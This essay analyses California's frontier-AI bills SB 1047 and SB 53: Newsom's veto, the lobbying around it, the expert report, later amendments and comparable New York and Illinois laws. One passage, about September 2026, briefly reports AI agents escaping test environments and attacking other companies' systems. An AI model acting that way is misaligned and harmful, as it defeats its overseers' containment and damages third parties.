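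Newsom's main warning about innovation is hard to follow. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as large ones, and that this could mean "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. Dangerous small models would not curtail innovation, so he presumably meant that the bill would, but he did not explain how or whose work it would stop.

Newsom spent more of his veto message on the bill's design. He wrote that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. A news report quoted by thezvi gives the example of a small model that might help run an electrical grid while a large one answers customer-service questions. Newsom thought a rule that covered only large models could give the public a false sense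 of security.

His other objection was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a phrase he did not define. He used similar words in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) when he asked a new group of experts to study how frontier models' capabilities and risks were developing.

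Newsom rejected the main federal objection, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

In his veto message, Newsom did not predict that companies, founders or engineers would leave, or mention China, tax revenue or open-weight models. Tech.co's *AI Safety Bill Blocked by California Governor* reports that he suggested the 32 companies might leave the state, but he did not write that in the message.

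### The Dreamforce remarks

Newsom had been much more direct on 17 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," Newsom said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years "could have a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* quotes him as saying that SB 1047 itself "can have a chilling effect on the industry".

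The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that Newsom also spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI. He said even the technology's biggest promoters shared those concerns.

The table compares press reports of these remarks with the message.

| Argument | Dreamforce, 17 September | Veto message, 29 September |
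|---|---|---|
| Relocation | No report of it | Absent |
| Chilling effect | Named as a danger of SB 1047 | Brief, general warning |
| China | No report of it | Absent |
| Leave it to Congress | California must lead because Washington has not acted | Rejected |
| Weak evidence of risk | Weighing "demonstrable" against "hypothetical" risks | Main objection |
| Regulation by model size | Other bills are "more surgical" | Main objection |

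Newsom's remark about "wrong bills" referred to the combined effect of several laws. It resembles the argument that a founder might leave because of what California could do next, even if moving would not free the company from SB 1047. But the remark gives no way to tell whether SB 1047 was one of the wrong bills. The same month, Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data before they release generative AI systems to Californians. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it applies to far more firms than SB 1047 would have, though it requires much less of each one.

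Investors did not seem to share his worry. Thezvi reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances from 46 to 20 percent on the day of the Dreamforce interview, but he saw no effect on technology share prices. He also found no major movement on the first trading day after the veto, and concluded that the bill could not have posed a substantial threat to the industry.

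This test can detect only a very large effect. If investors had thought SB 1047 would reduce the value of the chip-maker Nvidia by 10 percent, a 26-percentage-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised Nvidia's share price by about 2.6 percent. The price often moves that much on an ordinary day. It is also a poor measure of California's competitive position, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to a developer in Texas.

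### Why did Newsom veto the bill?

Newsom had good reason to care about the technology industry's health. Its booms and busts had helped turn a huge state budget surplus into a deficit, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, says in the article that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that caused the largest swings in income tax revenue.

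His record on other bills partly supports this explanation. In 2023 and 2024, he vetoed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. But he signed a 2024 law against "addictive feeds" for children over the opposition of trade groups that represent Meta and Google, so general sympathy for the technology industry cannot fully explain the veto.

Critics of the veto put more weight on lobbying and donations. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, reports that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. It also reports that Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, lobbied hard against the bill. The Los Angeles Times reports that Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000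 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. It adds that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying on dozens of policies, including SB 1047.

These facts show that opponents had access to Newsom, but not that access changed his decision. Supporters lobbied him too. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures, many of them prominent Democrats, asked him to sign. Newsom told the newspaper that with a bill like SB 1047, the outcome depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call" had been. If he meant this, the order of his phone calls may have mattered, but no public source lists those calls.

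Lobbying and economic worry are also hard to separate, because much of the lobbying consisted of economic warnings. In KQED's *California Blinks*, the political scientist Thad Kousser suggests that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have heard many companies call it dangerous and decided that a veto was safer. If so, competitiveness would have decided the veto even though nobody had shown that the bill would do economic harm.

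Newsom's national ambitions could have had the same effect. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, says in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that upsetting technology donors is frightening for a politician who may run for president. But a poll showed 62 percent support for the bill and 25 percent opposition, and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, had helped write the questions to keep them neutral. Ambition would therefore explain the veto only if Newsom cared more about donors than about voters, which is possible, since few voters were following the issue closely. KQED notes that his own plans were also presumably on hold, since Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee in 2024. On 30 September 2026, he was still undecided about running in 2028, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

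Pressure from Democrats in Congress shows more clearly in the veto message. Lofgren had argued that the science of testing was immature, and Newsom also demanded a firmer empirical basis. In a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats, she welcomed the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, praised him within an hour of the veto. But Newsom rejected the members' argument that Congress should deal with the matter. The members may have made the veto easier to defend within his party, though nothing public shows that he would have signed the bill without their letters.

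Newsom may also have meant what he wrote. At Dreamforce he had already distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, and most of the 17 AI bills he signed that season dealt with particular uses, such as deepfakes. On the day of the veto he also signed SB 896, which requires the state to assess how generative AI could threaten its critical infrastructure.

Newsom's handling of SB 1047 makes this explanation less convincing. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office as the bill went through the legislature. By contrast, Newsom said he had offered several amendments to the second truck bill. If he had wanted a different threshold in SB 1047, he could have asked for one, and Wiener had already rewritten much of the bill in response to other critics.

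### Reactions to the veto

Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. This only partly answers the criticism, because experts can write a bill before anyone has good evidence about the risks, and Wiener himself had conceded that federal guidance on testing was unfinished.

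Other supporters objected that the bill exempted smaller models to protect start-ups. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that singling out the most expensive models made sense, partly because it kept the market open to start-ups and other small firms. Opponents had warned for months that SB 1047 would crush start-ups, and Newsom now complained that it did not cover models a start-up could afford. thezvi found only one commentator, Ball, who thought even part of Newsom's explanation was sincere.

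The bill's opponents mostly praised Newsom for reasons he had hardly given. According to *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, Meta said the bill would have stifled innovation, hurt job creation and broken the state's tradition of open-source development, and Google thanked him for helping California "continue to lead". Andrew Ng opened his newsletter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!" Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just argued that small models might need regulation too.

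The veto also affected the debate in Washington, though not in the way Lofgren wanted. It encouraged Republicans who were trying to stop federal AI bills, according to Punchbowl News' *Newsom’s AI safety veto gives GOP regulatory skeptics ammo*.

### Was the size objection consistent with the worry about innovation?

The two objections do not strictly contradict each other, because a badly aimed rule can both burden harmless work and miss dangerous work. Newsom was also right that SB 1047 could have missed some dangers, since it would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, however dangerous the model was.

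Newsom was less accurate when he said the bill applied stringent standards to even the most "basic functions". The bill would have imposed no duties on a shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions.

Regulating by use would also cover many more firms. Suppose, using invented figures, that SB 1047 had cost five developers $20 million a year each, or $100 million in total, and that a use-based law cost each firm only $50,000. The use-based law would be cheaper overall only if it covered fewer than 2,000 firms, and the hospitals, banks and software start-ups that use AI in sensitive work could easily exceed that number. Somebody worried about a chilling effect would therefore normally welcome a high size threshold. If Newsom wanted to regulate small models and also protect innovation, he needed duties light enough for small firms to bear, and he did not describe any in his veto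 message.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is the best evidence of how much the size objection mattered to him. SB 53 also regulates models by size rather than use, and most of its duties apply only to large companies. If narrow coverage had been a decisive flaw in SB 1047, it should have been one in SB 53 too. But SB 53 asked much less of developers, so his decision to sign it is consistent with a concern about the burden on them. It is also consistent with his demand for evidence, because his expert group had reported by then.

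In September 2026 Newsom returned to some of the measures he had vetoed. He ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to require a "kill switch", outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. These incidents gave him the evidence of risk that he had found lacking in 2024, but they also alarmed voters, so he could have changed his mind or been responding to public opinion. Either way, he no longer treated the danger to California's lead as a sufficient reason to rule out such requirements.

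## How did competitiveness claims shape SB 53?

Competitiveness claims probably shaped SB 53 most before Wiener wrote its safety rules. In 2024, opponents warned that SB 1047's liability and shutdown provisions would hurt California companies and open models, and Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener left both provisions out of SB 53. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further in August and September 2025 to address what a committee analysis calls "opposition concerns", but the public record connects only a few of these later changes to a competitiveness claim.

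### The Working Group report

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise him on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li, SB 1047's best-known academic critic; Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They and 20 colleagues published their advice on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report sets out principles for future laws without arguing for or against any particular bill.

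Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both contributed. Joseph Gonzalez, who had written that the bill would kill open-source model development, was a senior adviser. Ion Stoica, another opponent, reviewed a draft in March, as did Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, two supporters of the bill. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to Ziosi, but that is weak evidence of his views in 2025.

The report's motto is "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on developers' knowledge of their own models but have ways to check their claims. The report recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of harm after models are released. It cited an index on which major developers averaged only 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks. None of the report's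 eight principles calls for a shutdown capability or new liability for harm.

The report also weakened Newsom's objection that SB 1047 had no empirical basis. It counted modelling, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. According to the report, evidence of risk had also grown since the veto. Anthropic, for example, had put extra safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

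The paper argued that developers disclosed so little that they could reveal much more with minimal harm to innovation, security or trade secrets, so California did not face a simple choice between safety and growth. The industry was not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which a gain in one of these goals means a loss in another. Companies already produced much of the information for their own use, so publishing it would cost little. This is a good argument for disclosure rules, but it would not have justified SB 1047's liability, because the main burden of liability is the risk of being sued.

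The paper used seat belts as its example of a "false safety-innovation binary". Car makers opposed them, but the federal government required them in all new cars from 1968, and the paper argued that this had neither made American manufacturers less competitive than foreign ones nor made cars unaffordable. It gave no figures. The comparison also makes the paper's case look stronger than it is, because foreign manufacturers had to fit seat belts too to sell cars in the United States. California would find it much harder to enforce its rules against a Chinese developer that publishes a model online. The paper partly conceded this, noting that governments can apply seat belt rules within a territory more easily than rules on computing.

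The California Report on Frontier AI Policy added a passage on national competitiveness after some commenters on the March draft raised the effect of California's policy on it. The report says that high standards of quality and safety have always helped American technology, and that a serious failure could damage the credibility of American AI while other countries are deciding whose systems to adopt. It gives no example of a country that lost its lead this way. Still, the passage gave Newsom a competitiveness argument for signing a safety law, and it came from experts he had chosen.

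### What Wiener left out in July

Three weeks after the report appeared, Wiener added safety rules to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have given him the "green light".

Wiener did not bring back SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on unreasonably risky releases. The best-documented reason is the report, which recommended disclosure. No public document says that he dropped liability to keep developers in California or to protect open-weight models. But the most plausible forecast of 2024, that developers would stop publishing the weights of their largest models, was based on liability. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had publicly worried about a "chilling effect". Competitiveness therefore probably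 played some part in his decision.

There is less evidence about the shutdown capability, which the 2024 campaign also targeted. Neither the report's principles nor the summer version of SB 53 included it, and the record contains no explanation.

Wiener's July bill was close to the disclosure law that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had proposed a year earlier. It left out Anthropic's proposal for shared liability after a catastrophe, which made it lighter on that point.

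### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent the governor a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He proposed that California treat a developer as complying with its rules once the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The letter does not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the European code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for national security risks.

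The case for this proposal is partly sound, since rewriting the same report for a second government makes nobody safer, and a federal agency can run tests that require secret information a state does not have. But the proposal would have excused developers from much more than duplicate work. A company can sign a code and then fail to follow it, and California would have depended on European officials to notice. An agreement on national security testing would not by itself require a company to publish a safety framework or protect its whistleblowers.

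Lehane also wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, OpenAI had voluntarily accepted most of the burden, and California's rules would have added little. His warnings about lost competitiveness therefore depend on differences between the two sets of rules, but he did not identify any.

The letter warned that California might create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" and fall behind other states or even countries. CEQA, a 1970 law, requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Opponents of a project can challenge the study in court, and critics blame the resulting delays for making housing in California scarce and expensive. The comparison was well chosen for a Californian governor, but it does not fit SB 53. CEQA causes delays because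 builders need approval and private groups can sue. Under SB 53, a developer needs no permission to release a model, and only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules.

Lehane urged Newsom to exempt small companies from rules that larger companies could bear more easily, and to avoid "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". He did not say that OpenAI itself might leave. His warning fits SB 1047 better than SB 53, which had no comparable liability by then.

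Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American rivals. The first claim is probably right for companies with no business in California. The second holds only if the rules would noticeably slow American developers, and the letter contains no estimate of the cost or delay. He then asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry, which is a thought experiment rather than evidence. Aerospace companies worked to detailed government specifications during the Space Race, so it is an odd example of success without official requirements.

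### The cuts of August and September

SB 53 was strongest in the version that the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analysed on 20 August. It included yearly independent audits from 2030, penalties of up to $10 million and whistleblower protection for contractors. It would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The committee passed an amended bill on 29 August, and further amendments followed in the first week of September.

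The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes and attributes them to opponents' concerns. A floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) repeats the list without the explanation. Neither document records who asked for which change. Wiener told a hearing that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. He said Newsom's office had not engaged with him on SB 1047.

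Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had also taken part in shaping SB 53. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the reporter asked who had made individual edits and why, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. The best available evidence about motives is therefore how well each change matches what companies and the Working Group had publicly requested.

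The Privacy Committee notes that the audit requirement matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so removing it went against the group's report. The Public Press calls auditing one of the report's top recommendations. The Working Group did praise outside evaluation because it is independent and can draw on thousands of people, but its most detailed proposal was to protect researchers from bans and lawsuits for testing models. SB 53 includes neither audits nor that protection. Commenters on the draft report had objected that AI evaluation was immature and lacked standards. That objection is practical rather than about competitiveness, and it is a weak reason to delete a requirement that would not have begun until 2030.

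SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies of developers' safety protocols. SB 53 has no equivalent power. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from what they publish. They must explain their redactions and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could presumably obtain that version in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to suspect a violation.

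The report offers little support for withholding this information from the state. It says companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government "at little risk" if the government kept it secure. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in a joint letter that developers should not have to disclose confidential information at all, even in a redacted document with reasons for each redaction. Wiener's statement on the bill says that redaction protects intellectual property. This connects the provision to a competitiveness claim, but the fear was that companies would lose secrets to rivals rather than leave California.

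Lawmakers also dropped the requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Large developers now send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The three trade groups still objected, claiming that the Working Group "warns against this level of disclosure". In the passage they quoted, the Working Group advised caution about disclosing specific vulnerabilities before anyone can fix them. It did not advise against giving a state agency a confidential summary.

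The maximum penalty in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the lowest level at which the penalties apply. The trade groups still called the $1 million maximum excessive for "a possible paperwork error". In their letter, as the committee reprinted it, they objected that the penalty was unfair but did not predict that companies would leave.

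Developers also no longer have to report stolen model weights within 15 days unless the theft leads to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of the weights could train away the model's safeguards. The report gives the change some support, because it favors starting incident reporting with a narrow set of harms so that trivial reports do not bury important ones. But the theft of a frontier model is serious, and is unlikely to happen often enough to overwhelm an agency.

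The state's own costs may explain some of the changes. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on its duties under the August version and said it could not absorb the cost. Lawmakers then moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and removed the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer." These changes may not have saved much, since the floor analysis estimates that the office's costs could also reach the low millions.

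In one late change, lawmakers made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, after Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had questioned the higher figure.

Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and smaller frontier developers kept only basic duties. This change has one of the clearest links to a competitiveness claim, because OpenAI had just asked Newsom to exempt small companies so they would not leave. According to the Public Press, the final thresholds covered only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

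The committee's explanation does not fit this change well, because the Chamber and its allies opposed a threshold based on company size. They wrote that small developers could also build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Working Group had given the same warning and example. Many of SB 1047's opponents had said in 2024 that it would crush start-ups, but in 2025 three leading trade groups complained that SB 53 did not do enough to cover small developers. The groups may have been sincere about the danger, but their large members also had a commercial reason to want smaller rivals to bear the same costs.

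The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document as meeting the incident reporting requirement, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The August summary does not mention this provision, so lawmakers may have added it after OpenAI's letter. OpenAI got only a small part of what it wanted, because neither the European code nor a private agreement with a federal agency qualifies. The provision is closer to the report's advice that states leave room for federal rules that offer comparable protection. The late amendments also added the ban on new local rules, which addresses the patchwork objection only for cities and counties.

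| Provision | What happened | Link to a competitiveness claim | Working Group report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Left out of SB 53 | Inferred from the veto | Emphasizes disclosure instead |
| Shutdown capability | Left out of SB 53 | Inferred from the veto | Not among its principles |
| Yearly audits | Cut after August | None on record | Points the other way |
| State access to unredacted plans | No equivalent in SB 53 | Yes: trade secrets | Points the other way |
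| Maximum penalty | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | None on record | No figure recommended |
| Reports of stolen weights | 15-day duty only after death or injury | None on record | Partial support |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Cut after August | None on record | Notes benefits and costs |
| Revenue threshold | Raised from $100 million to $500 million | Yes: start-ups might leave | Points the other way |
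| Acceptance of federal rules | Included for incident reports | Yes: patchwork | Supports it |
| Ban on new local rules | Added | Inferred: patchwork | Favours consistent rules |

### The final positions and the signing

By the Privacy Committee's hearing on 11 September, the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had thanked Wiener for his amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. Among other things, they wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, and warned that omitting this would leave "innovation chilled". This argument was weaker than in 2024, because SB 53 has no duty of care over modified copies.

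Other business groups opposed the bill outright, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned hard against SB 1047, or Google, Meta and OpenAI, which left the formal opposition to trade groups. Google took no public position, according to the Public Press, while Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation. OpenAI made its case in the letter to Newsom, but changed its stance on SB 53 in 2026.

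Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. In its letter, which the Privacy Committee reprints, Anthropic repeated that it preferred federal rules but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and wrote that the new bill would formalize what it and other frontier developers already did. It also made a competitiveness argument for regulation. Without a law, it argued, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with one another, whereas SB 53 would create "a level playing field".

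This argument is about competition between companies and does not show that California as a whole would gain. Anthropic also had an interest in it, because the law would stop rivals from saving money by abandoning their safety policies. Anthropic's claim that compliance would be cheap is more persuasive. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed similar practices, as Anthropic wrote, a law requiring those practices was unlikely to drive the companies away. Wiener made the same point in a press release on the California State Senate's website, presenting SB 53 as turning developers' voluntary promises into common rules.

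At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator from Newport Beach, asked Wiener how lawmakers could know they would not stifle innovation. He replied that safety would help innovation. If the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, he said, the public reaction could do far more damage than a light law. His reasoning is plausible, because strict rules often follow disasters, but it supports SB 53 only if the law makes a disaster less likely. The late amendments had removed some of the provisions that might have reduced that risk.

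Newsom's signing statement, which the Public Press quotes, also treated leadership as a reason to regulate. He wrote that California was "once again demonstrating our leadership" by protecting its residents while pressing the federal government to set national standards, and added that "the future happens here first." A year after his Dreamforce remarks, the lighter SB 53 let him claim that California led in both the AI industry and its regulation.

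### Threats to leave

In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported that technology companies had spent the year threatening to leave California if its politicians didn't back down from restrictive AI rules. According to *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025), activists thought the tactic had worked, because some politicians had weakened or dropped protections. The activists had lost several of these fights and were not neutral judges of why they lost. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the newspaper that the companies were basically threatening to hurt California's economy.

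The main example was AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in October. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if a chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. TechNet ran advertisements saying that the bill would harm innovation and leave students behind. PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) says that Newsom vetoed it because he feared companies would flee the state, but the words it quotes from his veto message do not support this. He wrote that California could not prepare young people for a future full of AI by preventing them from using it. He worried that the bill would unintentionally cut minors off from AI tools, which is a concern about companies withdrawing products rather than relocating. A company that moved to Texas would still have been subject to the bill, because it would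 still have had Californian children as users.

Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to make hiring and promotion decisions, but he signed SB 53 in the same season. If threats to leave influenced all three decisions, they did not stop him from signing an AI safety bill. SB 53 was also easier to sign because it restricted no product and had a frontier developer's support.

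OpenAI's restructuring offers better evidence that companies could bargain with their location. Because a non-profit controlled OpenAI, the company had to satisfy California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charities, before it could restructure. Bonta had concerns about the plan but decided not to oppose it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the company in California, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by PYMNTS. Such a promise matters to a state only if its officials think the company might otherwise leave. Bonta may have had other reasons for his decision, and the promise concerned the restructuring, not SB 53. But the episode shows how a company can gain from the possibility of leaving even when leaving would not free it from the state's AI safety law.

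## Do differing state laws put American AI developers at a disadvantage?

State laws on frontier safety put American developers at only a small disadvantage so far, because New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. A developer can satisfy all three states with one safety framework and one procedure for reporting incidents. New York and Illinois also require registration and charge fees, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for other AI laws, especially those on chatbots.

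### What a patchwork costs

For each new state law, a company's lawyers have to review more rules and its staff have to file more reports. If two states' rules are incompatible, the company has to build separate versions of its product or stay out of one state. Much of this work costs the same whatever the company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned in December 2026 that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

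A Chinese developer with no American business bears none of these costs. Frazier warned a House Judiciary subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall American AI while the country's adversaries pushed ahead.

A simple model separates the costs. Let *F* be the yearly cost of complying with the first law and *s* the cost of each similar law after it. Let *c* be the cost of each conflicting duty, meaning one that a company cannot meet with the product or document it uses in other states. With *n* laws and *k* conflicting duties:

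Total yearly cost = *F* + *s*(*n* − 1) + *ck*

Suppose that *F* is $20 million, *s* is $1 million and *c* is $15 million. These figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Calculation, in millions | Total per year | Extra cost compared with one law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law | 20 | $20 million | $0 |
| Three similar laws | 20 + 2 | $22 million | $2 million |
| Fifty similar laws | 20 + 49 | $69 million | $49 million |
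| Three laws with two conflicting duties | 20 + 2 + 30 | $52 million | $32 million |

Only the last column is a cost of differing state laws, since a company would also pay the first $20 million under a single federal law. Someone who objects to the whole $22 million is objecting to regulation in general, whether state or federal.

In this example, one conflicting duty costs as much as 15 more laws like the first. It is therefore hard to judge the burden from the number of state laws without knowing how much the laws differ.

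The model also supports the point about small firms. Two extra laws would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.4 percent of that revenue, but a company with $10 billion 0.02 percent. With fifty similar laws, the extra cost would be almost 10 percent of revenue for the smaller company and about 0.5 percent for the larger one.

### California, New York and Illinois compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law but gives developers until 2028 to publish a framework and begin audits.

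The table compares the duties in the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, with those in SB 53 and those in the Illinois law as summarized in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Effect of the later laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | Duplicate |
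| Safety framework | Published and followed | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same, from 2028 | Duplicate |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes; machine-readable for large developers | Duplicate; Illinois adds a format |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Same as New York | Duplicate |
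| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Add a shorter deadline |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Illinois adds |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee | Add |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes | Illinois duplicates |
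| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Add |

None of these duties conflict, so a developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere. For example, if it reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. But in New York, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it may have to report before it has finished investigating. It can file an amended report later.

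The documents also overlap closely. California and New York list the same ten topics for the safety framework, and both let a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card many companies already publish with a new model. Latham & Watkins expects that companies prepared for California and New York can meet Illinois' overlapping requirements with "only modest adjustments". Another law firm, Wiley, emphasises the differences in its briefing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the law "another unique state standard" and singles out the 72-hour deadline. The two firms agree about what the laws contain, and the deadline would count in the model as part of the small cost *s*, because it doesn't require a company to change anything it does for California.

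Fees rise more directly with the number of states than any other cost. New York and Illinois both make large developers share the cost of running their laws. If New York's new office cost $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million, twice the model's figure for the whole cost of an additional law. Twenty states with similar offices would cost each developer $40 million a year. A federal regulator might charge a fee too, but developers would be paying for one office instead of twenty.

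New York also prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and a late filing can cost $1,000 a day. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. Waiting for permission would help foreign rivals much more than a few million dollars of paperwork would.

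Penalties can also add up across states. A developer that broke its own safety framework could owe up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. For a later violation, the combined maximum would be $7 million. The $7 million is only 1.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company that faces these penalties.

### Illinois' audits

The largest new duty in the Illinois law is an annual audit. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version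 of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Most of the cost of an audit comes from stricter regulation, not from differences between state laws, since a national law with the same requirement would cost about as much. Differing laws would add to the cost if several states required separate audits, which could happen if they set different rules on auditors' independence or expertise. Separate audits would be expensive if auditors were scarce, and Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no auditing experience.

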